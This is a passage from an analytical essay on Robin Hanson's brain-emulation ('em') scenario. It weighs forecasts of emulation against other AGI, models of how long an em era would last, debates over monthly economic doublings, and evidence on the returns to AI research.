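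Hanson has a general reason to doubt that one method will replace all the others. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues that AI progress is unlikely to be "lumpy", that is, to come in a few large jumps without much warning. His evidence includes academic citations, which show no such jumps in any field. But a method can replace the others through thousands of small improvements, none of which shows up as a jump in citations.

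### What happened after 2012

Between 2012 and 2026, the typical field should have covered another 3.5–7% of the original distance at Hanson's pace. At least some of the areas he asked about have progressed much faster. The system that impressed him most at the 2012 conference wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges considered 26.7% of its sentences true, and only 7.9% described an important event in the video. Commercial AI models now do this fairly well, and the same models translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems. A single approach, training very large neural networks on huge amounts of data, overtook older methods in several of the fields Hanson surveyed, much as McCluskey had suspected one might.

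METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

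Here too, the answer to Hanson's question depends on the scale used. Suppose that replacing most workers would take a model that can handle a year's work, or 2,000 hours. Sixteen hours is only 0.8% of that, but getting from 3.5 minutes to 2,000 hours takes about fifteen doublings, and models made eight of them in three years. Nobody knows whether the remaining seven will be as easy. They may be harder, because a year's work involves remembering what happened months earlier, dealing with colleagues and noticing that the original plan was a mistake.

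The change was faster still on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all the puzzles, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March. By September, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation says it isn't claiming the model is AGI. The test is probably a poor guide to how far models are from doing most jobs, since they can go from failing it to nearly passing it in six months.

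AI has also started to do some of the research that might produce better AI. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make this estimate, so it deserves some caution. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

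All this makes Hanson's steady pace look badly wrong for computer work with results that are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) limits its claim to such work in software engineering (SWE). The author also expects progress to be decidedly faster in 2026 than in 2025, after previously expecting it to be a bit slower. A programmer can run a test to see whether code works, but much other work, such as hiring someone or treating a chronic illness, has no such test or has one that takes years.

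The measures also cover almost no manual work. Aaron Dollar's answer of under 1% for robotic grasping might have held up much better than the answers on language. If so, ems could still have jobs even if software did most office work, because they could control robot bodies with the skill that people already have. Somebody would have to build those bodies, and the ems would need to learn to use them.

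Hanson prefers to judge AI by how much people pay for it. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he observes that human workers earn far more than machines do, machines more than computers, and computers far more than AI, whose share has long been very low and has risen very slowly. The share is still low, but it is no longer rising slowly. Axios reported in September 2026, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, which is less than a tenth of one percent of the world economy. Sherwood News put the company's figure for 2025 at just over $20 billion. If revenue tripled every year, it would go from $70 billion to a tenth of world output in about five years. Few things grow that fast for that long, but since the share can triple in a year, its small size is weak evidence of a long wait.

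### Current forecasts for both routes

The best-known forecast for emulation comes from Sandberg (2014). *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* ran a simple model many times, drawing different values each time for the computing an emulation would need, the money available, and the progress of scanning and neuroscience. If emulation is possible, it had a significant chance in the model of arriving before 2064. It tended to arrive earlier in runs where a less detailed emulation was enough. The reference page *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives 2064 as Sandberg's median. An earlier version of the paper put the median at 2059, with a quarter of the probability before 2047 and a quarter after 2074. The forecast is mainly of historical interest because it predates both expansion microscopy and software that can proofread most of a connectome.

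In a newer forecast, published in 2026, Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate model of a small brain, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years, probably for about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic. They could slip by ten years for the mouse and by 20 to 50 for the human, which would put a human emulation between the late 2060s and the end of the century. This would be a generic brain, so an em who remembers how to do a particular job would take longer. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the work enormously, because the work has dozens of sequential steps, many of which depend on how fast chemicals soak into tissue.

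Forecasts for non-em AI are now much earlier, though their definitions vary. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts gave a median chance of 80% that this happens before 2100 and, assuming it does, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, said 2047. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

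AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an earlier milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. FutureSearch notes that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland had pushed their AGI dates later during 2025 before bringing them forward again. FutureSearch defines AGI as AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. This definition is unusually relevant here because it includes cost, which many others omit, and software that costs more than an em won't displace one.

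| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Forecast made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | Human emulation, if possible | Median 2064 | 2014 |
| Schons | Generic human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20–50 years later | 2026 |
| Hanson | Human-level AI, including ems | Median about 2150 | Early 2020s |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI better than top professionals at non-physical work | Median 2050, if before 2100 | 2026 |
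| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 | 2026 |

Hanson's date of 2150 covers ems as well as other AI. He was answering a question about any machine that matches or exceeds most humans at every kind of thinking, and he thought an em was "a bit more likely" than a language model to be the first. The date is later than the century or so that he gave ems in his book. He was pretty sure that neither ems nor other human-level AI would arrive within thirty years, and offered to bet on it. He mentioned GPT-3 and DALL-E as the systems in the news, so his answer dates from before most of the progress described above. He based the date on AI's small and slowly growing share of pay. He also distrusted impressive demonstrations, because they had appeared in every decade since 1950. Some of them had led him to leave graduate school for Silicon Valley in 1983, and he had been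 quite wrong about how near human-level AI was.

### Which is likely to come first

Most of these forecasts imply that non-em AGI will come first, usually by decades. As of October 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 1% chance that emulation will be the first route to human-level digital intelligence (*Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*, 2016). On a related question, the median date for emulating a human brain in full was November 2073, with a range from 2042 to 2207.

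That 1% may be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecast implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, since half of the 80% falls before then. That leaves a 60% chance that AGI will not have arrived by Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. Someone who believed both forecasts would be quite unsure which will come first. But this combination deserves little weight, because it pairs a slow forecast for AI with a fast one for emulation. Tracing neurons depends on machine learning, so if brain research goes unusually well, AI probably will too. Schons's date is also for a generic emulation, which would still fall short of a cheap em.

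For cheap ems to come first, AI would probably have to stall for decades. A pause of a year or two would make no difference, because the forecasts are so far apart. The cause of a longer slowdown would also matter. If chips stopped improving, progress would slow on both AI and ems, since ems need much cheaper computing to compete with workers. If new training methods stopped producing better models while chips and microscopes kept improving, ems would be more likely to come first. Their chances would improve further if governments agreed to restrict advanced AI but exempted emulation. Such an agreement would have to last until at least the 2050s and stop AI developers from using what the emulation projects published.

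Money could help emulation, because the field is tiny. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. Schons expects a human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars, which is small compared with the hundreds of billions now going into AI. A funder with that much money could buy thousands of microscopes and run many experiments side by side. Money would help less with finding the update rules, because it can't make a mouse form a long-term memory faster.

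The difference funding would make therefore depends on how soon AGI would otherwise arrive. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, a programme begun now would have to finish more than a decade before Schons's optimistic date to beat it, and would probably fail. If AGI arrives in 2060, the same programme might produce a working em first. But in that case AI would presumably be well advanced by the time ems were cheap, so the gap would be much narrower than the centuries of research Hanson had in mind. A gap that wide would require AI progress to stall early and not resume, whereas AI has mostly kept advancing since 2012.

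## How the remaining research sets the length of an emulation era

If ems became cheap while radically better AGI was still far off, how long they kept their jobs would depend on how much research remained. Hanson measures that research in doublings of the world economy. At the pace he inferred from AI researchers' answers, the typical field needs two to four centuries to reach human level. If the economy doubles every fifteen years, three centuries contain twenty doublings. If ems become cheap when AI is halfway to human level, ten doublings remain, and an em economy that doubles every month would complete them in ten months.

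The assumption that AI research keeps pace with the economy is the doubtful step. Hanson assumes this because the economy now grows mainly through innovation, so output doubles only when people have become, on average, twice as good at what they do across all sectors. He expects AI research to advance with this general innovation, as farming and medicine do. A faster economy would then shorten the time to better AGI, but the number of doublings needed to reach it would stay the same. This is his main answer to readers who expect better AGI within hours of the first cheap ems.

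### A formula for the era

The argument can be written as a formula:

N = G / (s × k)

The era lasts until the remaining AI research is done, which takes N = G/(s × k) doublings of the economy. G is the research remaining when ems become cheap, measured in doublings of innovation. The share of em growth that comes from innovation, rather than from making more ems and machines, is s, and k is the speed of AI research relative to innovation elsewhere. Each time the economy doubles, innovation in general advances by s doublings and AI research by s × k. Multiplying N by the economy's doubling time gives the era's length in calendar time.

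Hanson thinks s and k both stay fairly close to one. Given his doubts about how much studying ems would help AI developers, k = 2 is already a generous case, and it would still leave five doublings. If half of em growth came from making more ems, each doubling would contain only half as much innovation and the era would last for twenty. With G = 10, the cases are:

| s | k | Doublings | Calendar time, doubling monthly | Time for an em at 1,200 times human speed |
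|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 months | 1,000 years |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 months | 500 years |
| 1/2 | 1 | 20 | 20 months | 2,000 years |
| 1/2 | 100 | 0.2 | 6 days | 20 years |

The case with k = 100 rests on an assumption Hanson would reject, but it illustrates how far k must rise before the era shrinks to days. With s at one half, k would have to be almost 3,000 for better AGI to arrive within five hours. Anyone who expects that must think either that AI research would advance enormously faster than every other field or that far fewer than ten doublings of research would remain.

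G also depends on how fast the economy grows today. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, world output doubled in the fifteen years to 1975 and again in the twenty years to 1995, and has taken more than twenty years to double since. At twenty years per doubling, three centuries contain only fifteen doublings, and half of that is 7.5. In Hanson's calculation, slower growth today therefore shortens the em era, because the same years of research span fewer doublings.

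### Growth from copying

Hanson expects innovation to matter less to ems than to us, because their economy can grow so much by adding inputs. When a reader asked him what ems would produce more of every month, he answered that they would mostly produce what they need to subsist, such as computers, energy and cooling. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) also finds that automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would by itself sharply raise growth. Such an economy could double several times with very few new discoveries.

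But this makes the number of doublings a poor measure of how long the era lasts. Suppose an em economy doubles once a year, entirely through innovation, so that a ten-doubling gap takes ten years to close. Now suppose it also builds ems and factories so quickly that output doubles every month, while discoveries keep coming at the old pace. Innovation's share of growth, s, falls to one twelfth and the number of doublings rises to 120, but the gap still takes ten years to close because that time depends on the pace of innovation. To close the gap in ten months, innovation itself would have to run 180 times as fast as it does today, which is a much stronger claim than saying that output grows 180 times as fast.

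Hanson's growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* shows that economic growth can speed up greatly without faster technological progress. The model assumes that computer prices halve every two years and that general technology improves by 1% a year, both before and after machines take over human jobs. Output still goes from doubling every 16 years to doubling every 18 months, so computer prices go from halving eight times per doubling of output to less than once. If AI research also kept to its old pace, 150 years of remaining work would still take 150 years, and the economy would double about a hundred times in that period, which is physically absurd.

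Hanson fixed these rates to keep his estimates conservative, but innovation would surely speed up in a much larger economy. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes a feedback loop in which more ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people started having fewer children as they got richer. Ems could restore it, since a richer em economy would make more ems, and any em could be an inventor. Copying and innovation are therefore not really separate sources of growth, and s is rougher than the formula suggests. Hanson's ten months is reasonable only if vast numbers of extra ems would speed up discovery about as much as they speed up production.

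### A century in a month

Hanson expects typical ems to run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into one economic doubling, so that their training stays useful until they retire. At one doubling a month, that takes about 1,200 times human speed, close to the thousandfold speed in his book. Ten doublings would then feel like a thousand years to them. He also expects ems to become too inflexible to compete with younger ones after a few subjective centuries, so there would be perhaps three to five generations of workers in that thousand years.

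The figure of a century per doubling doesn't depend on the economy doubling monthly. If it doubled once a year, an em running at a hundred times human speed could fit the same career into one doubling. Ems might run faster than that for other reasons, since the cost per subjective hour would be about the same, and they would then experience even more time. Either way, the subjective length of the era depends mostly on the number of doublings and much less on how long each one takes.

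The amount of subjective time that would make the scenario worth studying is partly a matter of taste. In *AGI Timelines*, McCluskey considers the book still pretty valuable if a world dominated by ems lasts for even one subjective decade. A decade is a tenth of a doubling, or three days on the calendar, and the era with k = 100 lasts ten subjective years longer than that.

But the test concerns a world that ems already dominate, and they probably couldn't come to dominate it in six days. They can't do most of the world's paid work until someone manufactures hardware for billions of them, and at one doubling a month the economy grows by only 15% in six days. In that time the first ems could write a lot of software, quarrel with one another and even start religions. They couldn't build a dense city, because thinking faster doesn't make concrete set faster. A very short era could confirm some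 of Hanson's predictions about careers and customs, but hardly any about cities, wages or growth.

### AI research against the economy since 2016

The decade since Hanson published his book is a rough test of whether AI research keeps pace with the economy. If the economy doubles every fifteen years, it went through two-thirds of a doubling in that time. Hanson's ladder has twenty rungs from 2016 to human-level AI, so with k = 1 the typical field should have covered one-thirtieth of the distance, or just over 3%. If it covered a fraction f, then k = 30f.

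A higher k does more damage to the scenario than the formula suggests, because AI research also goes faster before ems arrive. Hanson expected ems within roughly a century, which is 6.7 doublings at today's pace. Suppose that they take the full century, that k stays the same throughout, and that s = 1:

| Distance covered, 2016–2026 | k | G when ems arrive | Doublings in the era |
|---|---|---|---|
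| 3.3% | 1 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 6.7% | 2 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 |

AI research would only have to stay three times faster than other innovation, not a hundred times, to rule out an em era, because AI would then reach human level just as ems became cheap. Software that only matches humans might not displace ems immediately, but the gap before it did would be far shorter than ten doublings.

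Nobody knows what fraction AI covered. A tenth looks low for work done at a computer, given AI's progress in language, programming and mathematics, though it may be too high for manual work. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who study the economics of AI, disagree with Hanson's extrapolation from AI's small share of the economy. They prefer to ask how many core abilities AI would need for a very broad economic impact, and how many of them it has gained in the past ten or fifteen years. If it needed ten and had gained three in the decade, f would be 30% and k would be 9. The answer depends heavily on who writes the list, but any list on which AI has gained at least one ability in ten gives a k of at least 3.

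It is harder to say whether such a pace can last. *Thoughts by a non economist on AI and economics* points out that recent progress has depended on exponential growth in computing, staff, data and investment. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing used to train models doubles every six months. At that rate, it grows about a millionfold in a decade, while the economy less than doubles. AI developers can't keep taking a growing share of the world's resources indefinitely. If they already spent 1% of world output, their share could double fewer than seven times before reaching 100%. Their budgets could then grow only as fast as the economy, as Hanson assumes.

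That is a good reason not to project a high k over a whole century, but the boom might not have to last that long. At k = 9, AI would climb all twenty rungs in about 33 years. Hanson's argument requires the boom to end soon and progress to slow a lot afterwards.

Hanson expects slower progress because computer hardware has been improving more slowly than it used to. He thinks better hardware makes better algorithms possible, so a hardware slowdown would also slow progress in algorithms. McCluskey gives this claim less than a 50% chance of being true. The paper Hanson cites for it shows that hardware and algorithms have improved at similar rates, which could equally happen if something else were driving both.

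Hanson had argued nearly the opposite in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). He expected computers to improve even faster once they made up most of the workforce, because people would use them more and spend more on developing them. This seems the better argument for the period after ems arrive, when computers would make up a large part of the economy. Cheaper computing would help AI developers, but it would also lower the price of the ems they had to beat.

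The past decade can't support predictions that k will be 100 or 3,000 in an em economy either. Even if AI had reached human level since 2016, k would have been only 30. Anyone who expects those higher values has to explain what ems would add to AI research that the largest investment boom in the field's history didn't.

### Could an economy double every month?

The monthly doubling has drawn stronger objections from economists than the count of doublings has. Bryan Caplan, an economist and a colleague of Hanson's, called it the book's "single craziest claim" in his 2016 review for the website Econlib. He expects bottlenecks everywhere, from zoning and other regulation to natural resources and suitable land. He also argues that if ems were bad at even one crucial task, humans would have to do it at human speed. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. In *Hanson's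 Predictions*, he accepts that an em economy might grow "much faster", by which he means a few extra percentage points a year.

Hanson bases his estimate on how fast factories could copy themselves and on past jumps in growth. Caplan quotes the book's example of 3D printers, some of which can make about half of their own parts in three days. If making the other half took as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about a week, and if it took ten times as long, in about five weeks. Hanson also calculates that another jump in growth as large as those that came with farming and industry would cut the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month.

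The historical argument is weaker than it looks. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson puts the past jumps at 60-fold to 250-fold. If the economy starts out doubling every fifteen years, jumps of that size would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, not to the week to a month that he states.

The shorter figures match those in an earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. Its preferred version puts the next doubling time between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. This version assumes that industry's underlying doubling time is 6.3 years and that the world is still gradually speeding up towards it, but doublings have been getting longer since 1975. A simpler version fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, and allows a next doubling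 time of anything from eighteen days to four years. The historical data therefore give some support to a large jump in the growth rate, but not to a doubling time of one month in particular.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that one could also have used bottlenecks to rule out the earlier jumps to farming and industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them, and a city or nation that did so first in an em world might quickly dominate the rest. Caplan answers that a monthly doubling would mean overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, since bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He calls odds of one in a million generous, even assuming that ems exist, and predicts, without surveying them, that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree with him. Caplan goes further in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, saying that the world economy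 will never double even annually.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 analysis, puts numbers on several of the bottlenecks. It uses data on 398 sectors of the American economy to work out what each needs from the others, such as the steel and electronics that go into machinery. It then replaces every worker with computers and robots costing $30,000 each, and calculates the fastest rate at which all the sectors could grow together. After allowing for poorer ores, a switch away from fossil fuels and construction time, it finds that the economy doubles every 9 to 14 months if it reinvests everything. With ordinary levels of consumption, doubling takes 1.2 to 2.2 years. These figures assume no new technology beyond automation.

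This counts against Caplan's claim that the economy could never double in a year, at least if machines can do all the work. Hanson's growth model also suggests rapid growth. Even when he reserves some jobs for humans, reducing labour's weight in production from 25% to 5% instead of to zero, the economy doubles in 27 months. But neither calculation accounts for zoning boards or voters, who might well refuse to allow construction at that pace.

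The analysis also doesn't get close to a monthly doubling time, partly because construction takes too long. Tesla built its Shanghai factory remarkably fast, in 168 days, but an economy that doubled monthly would grow about 46-fold in that time. It would have to build factories in weeks or do without them.

Computer chips may be another. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that doubling the production of advanced chips every year would be hard, and its author replied that chips are only a small part of the capital needed. That is true if one server can replace more than a hundred workers, as the analysis assumes. But when ems first become cheap, the computing for each one will cost about as much as a human wage, so chips would be a far larger expense and the objection would be stronger.

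Growth would also take time to speed up. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson estimated that if the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would start doubling annually within three years of the first clear change, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. In a later passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he allowed roughly a decade for the transition, followed by doublings every few months or faster. On that timeline, several of the ten doublings would happen much more slowly, and the era would last years even if the economy eventually doubled every month.

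| Basis for the doubling time | Doubling time | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's book | 1 month | 10 months |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, everything reinvested | 9–14 months | 7.5–12 years |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, with consumption | 1.2–2.2 years | 12–22 years |
| Hanson's growth model | 18 months | 15 years |
| Twice today's growth rate, which would amaze Caplan | 7.5 years | 75 years |

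If ems and robots can do nearly all the work, a doubling time of a year or two looks better supported than a month or several years. Ten doublings would take a decade or two, so if AI research still kept pace with the economy, Caplan's objection would imply a much longer em era than Hanson expects.

But bottlenecks in construction and mining might hardly slow AI research, which depends much less on either. Suppose these bottlenecks limit the economy to one doubling a year, while AI research goes as fast as Hanson expected in an economy that doubles monthly. Better AGI would still arrive after ten months, before the economy had doubled once.

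## How much faster emulated researchers would finish the work

Slow construction and mining might hold back an em economy without holding back AI research. The length of the em era would then depend on how fast researchers could work. A company could copy its best em researcher a million times and run each copy much faster than a human thinks. Some of Hanson's readers conclude from this that better AGI would follow cheap ems almost at once.

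### Three centuries in a tenth of a second

Hanson reports their argument like this. Until now, only about a thousand AI researchers of average quality have been at work at any one time. Once ems are cheap, someone could run a million of them, each a hundred times as good as the average researcher and a million times as fast as a human. Progress would then speed up by a factor of

(10⁶ × 100 × 10⁶) / 1,000 = 10¹¹

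At a hundred billion times the present pace, three centuries of research would take about a tenth of a second. The reward for finishing first would be so large that somebody would pay for that speed.

Hanson disagrees with nearly every part of this. He doubts that progress rises in proportion to the number of researchers. He says that doubling the researchers in a field probably doubles its papers but not its useful results, and that where people have measured the effect, progress looks more like the square root of the number of researchers. But even square-root growth would make the em era very short. The square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, and at that speedup three centuries of research would take about eight hours.

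He also thinks the argument exaggerates how much researchers differ. Some publish many more papers than others, but nobody can predict very well who will, and a young copy of a star might do nothing special in another field. This is a fair point about humans, but employers of ems could test it by giving twenty copies of the same person twenty different problems and seeing how many they solve. The correction is small in any case, since even if every em were only average, three centuries of work would take about ten seconds, or three and a half days with square-root returns.

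He also replies that the same approach would speed up any field not limited by the speed of physical processes, so AI research would gain only modestly on the rest of the economy, and many economic doublings would still fit into the era. But doubling the economy also takes factories, and no factory can double its output in a hundredth of a second. If research went a hundred billion times as fast, AI developers would finish before the economy had grown at all. This reply therefore works only if something else has already ruled out such speeds.

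The cost of fast ems does rule them out. An em that runs at a million times human speed costs at least a million times as much as one at human speed, so a million of them need at least as much hardware as a trillion human-speed ems. Renting that hardware for a tenth of a second would cost only about $660 million, at $25 for each hour of human-speed thought, but that much hardware wouldn't exist yet. Suppose the world's computers can run ten million human-speed ems when ems first become cheap. Reaching a trillion would take almost seventeen doublings, which in an economy that doubles monthly is longer than the whole era in Hanson's main example.

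A less extravagant project could start sooner. If someone took over all those computers on the first day, ten million ems of average quality would be ten thousand times the argument's thousand researchers. They would finish three centuries of research in eleven days with proportional returns, or in three years with square-root returns. Hanson's answer therefore depends mostly on the cost of hardware, but it also requires diminishing returns.

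### Shulman's project

Carl Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, made a more careful case for very fast progress in response to Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom*, where a project starts selling ems once they cost much less than human workers. Shulman pointed out that running another copy of one of the project's engineers would by then be cheaper than hiring anybody. A fast copy could also learn an unfamiliar field sooner than the project could recruit an expert in it. From then on, the project would run short of computers rather than skilled people.

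A few thousand humans, many of them not especially talented, would have been making good progress until that moment. Shulman expected a government to take over the project and give it a large part of the country's computing capacity, enough for many millions of ems at human speed. They would improve the emulation software so that the same computers could run more ems, which would then improve it further. He wrote this as

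ds/dt = h × e(s)

where s is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving ems, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run. He treated h as fixed in the short run. Steady doubling, he said, would require e to depend on s in a very specific way. With much less hardware than that, progress would slow to a crawl, and with ten times more there would be an explosion.

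The last claim fails for the simplest kind of relationship. Suppose that each doubling of s multiplies e by 2^r, for some fixed number r. Then r alone determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and hardware affects only how long everything takes. If 3,000 people worked on the project for ten years, s starts at 30,000 researcher-years, and ten million ems would repeat all of that work in about 26 hours. How soon they could make ems ten or a hundred times cheaper to run depends enormously on r:

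| r | Ems ten times cheaper | Ems a hundred times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 7 months | 78 years |
| 0.5 | 20 days | 7 months |
| 1 | 2.5 days | 5 days |
| 1.25 | 1.6 days | 2.6 days |

Ten times as much hardware would divide every time in the table by ten, so even the slowest project would progress quickly at first. The table assumes that ems never duplicate one another's work or wait for an experiment, and that a hundredfold improvement is physically possible. It also covers only cheaper ems; radically better AGI would take further research, although the project would have many more researchers to do it.

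Hanson replied in the comments that Shulman's argument showed "a basic economic confusion". He argued that a company that can run an em for $1 an hour and rent it out for $25 gives up $25 for every hour it keeps the em for its own research, so it has no real advantage over anyone else with money. Shulman answered that renting out ems would risk leaking their design, and competition would then destroy the profits. A company that kept its secret could earn far more by improving its ems first. Meanwhile, the ems could pay for themselves by making music, games and books, which the company could sell online without saying who made them.

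The economist James Miller thought that rivals could borrow the money to catch up. Shulman agreed, but only if lenders could count on repayment and governments didn't seize the technology. Their exchange was mostly about who would lead the research. The length of the era depends more on the fact that ems would remove a shortage of researchers. Nobody employs ten million AI researchers today, partly because ten million people with the right abilities don't exist. A government that could copy the best ones might well pay $25 an hour for each of the ten million, or $6 billion a day in total.

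### When research effort doubles every month

Neither Hanson nor Shulman calculated how long the research would take if effort started at today's level and then doubled every month along with the em economy. A simple model gives an answer. Let Y be the years of research that remain at today's pace, and suppose the pace of progress varies as research effort to the power p. The number of months needed is then

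T = (1/p) × log₂(1 + 12 × Y × p × ln 2)

Proportional returns mean that p is 1, and square-root returns mean that it is ½.

| Research remaining at today's pace | Proportional returns | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5.4 months | 8.9 months |
| 150 years | 10.3 months | 18.6 months |
| 1,500 years | 13.6 months | 25.2 months |

A gap thirty times as wide takes only about twice as long to close, because the era's length grows with the logarithm of the gap. When effort grows exponentially, researchers do most of the work near the end. With proportional returns, they do about half of it in the last month, so doubling the gap adds about one month to the era, or two months with square-root returns.

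This makes the dispute over how much research remains less important than it seems. Someone who thinks Hanson's 150 years should be five, because AI has advanced so quickly since 2012, should expect an era about half as long, even though one-thirtieth as much research would remain. In this model, research effort takes months to build up. Converting five years directly into economic doublings gives only a third of a doubling, or ten days, because it assumes that research speeds up as soon as the economy does. If effort doubled once a year instead of once a month, 150 years of research would take 6.7 years with proportional returns and 11.5 years with square-root returns, and five years of research would take between two and three years.

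A higher starting level of effort also shortens the era. With proportional returns, starting at a hundred times today's effort has the same effect as making the gap a hundred times narrower, and with square-root returns it has the same effect as making the gap ten times narrower. With 150 years of research remaining and monthly doublings, the model gives:

| Effort on the first day, compared with today | Proportional returns | Square-root returns |
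|---|---|---|
| The same | 10.3 months | 18.6 months |
| 100 times | 3.8 months | 12 months |
| 10,000 times | 5 days | 5.7 months |
| 1,000,000 times | 80 minutes | 6 weeks |

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put the number of researchers at today's leading AI companies in the thousands. If there are 5,000, a hundredfold first jump would take 500,000 ems. At $25 an hour, running them around the clock would cost about $110 billion a year, which a government or a few very rich companies could afford. A ten-thousandfold jump would take 50 million ems and cost $11 trillion a year, and the computers probably wouldn't exist yet. With a plausible jump, the era would therefore last somewhere between four months and a year, if ems initially cost as much as human labour.

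Chan and colleagues estimate that one AI company's current computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They assume AI that matches human experts and costs no more to run than today's models. Ems would cost far more to run at first, so they would increase the number of researchers by less.

If ideas get harder to find, research continues "at today's pace" only as long as effort keeps growing. Suppose that AI research has kept a steady pace because effort doubles every fifteen years with the economy. Another 150 years at that pace would then take as much work as 22,000 years at today's level of effort. This lengthens the era only from 10.3 months to 17.5, because its length grows roughly with the logarithm of the work. Effort grows much faster in a boom. If it triples every year, five more years at the same pace take as much work as 220 years at today's level, which lengthens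 the era from 5.4 months to almost 11.

### Evidence on the returns to research

Hanson's evidence for square-root returns is thin. One of the two studies he cites, by Alston and colleagues, is the one on government-funded crop research, and Alexander added in his *Book Review* that private research usually has a much larger effect. The other study, by Ulku, is the thirty-country one that McCluskey brought up in *AGI Timelines*. Ulku found that a country's accumulated research is related to how much it innovates, and its innovation to its income per person, but she found no evidence that innovation rises in proportion to accumulated research. That fits Hanson's general point but doesn't specifically support a square root. McCluskey couldn't tell whether Ulku's results contradict the paper Alexander cites on private research.

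Hanson also argues more generally that innovation rises less than proportionally with the number of researchers. Only a tiny fraction of people do formal research, so if innovation rose in proportion to their number, every country would be spending far too little on them. Countries that spent more should then grow much faster, yet studies find at most a modest effect. But a country can use ideas that other countries discover, so its growth may be a poor measure of the value of its own research. Hanson's claim that most innovation happens outside formal research fits AI less well than farming or retail, because the research staff of a few companies produce much of the progress in AI.

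Economists usually separate two effects that a square root lumps together. In the model from which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, begin, technology A improves according to

dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

where R is research effort and θ is a constant. If λ is less than one, researchers get in one another's way or duplicate work. If β is greater than zero, ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The ratio λ/β is the r in the table on Shulman's project, provided that ems don't duplicate work. It tells us how many times technology doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort.

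The best-known evidence comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who found in 2020 that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed many more researchers to keep advancing at the same rate. They estimate r at about 0.32 for the whole American economy, so each doubling of research effort raises productivity by about 25%. If AI research were like that, Shulman's ems would get ten times cheaper within months and then hardly improve for decades.

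*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) warns against trusting the 0.32 estimate too much. The estimate is reliable only if adding researchers produces substantially more ideas, and neither Bloom's paper nor its data supports that assumption. Slow productivity growth despite many more researchers might mean ideas have become harder to find, but it might also mean most of the extra researchers contributed little.

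Estimates of r for software are much higher. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses 1.25, based on fields such as computer vision and computer chess. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that once AI can do all AI research, an r in that range would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, if nothing else held it back.

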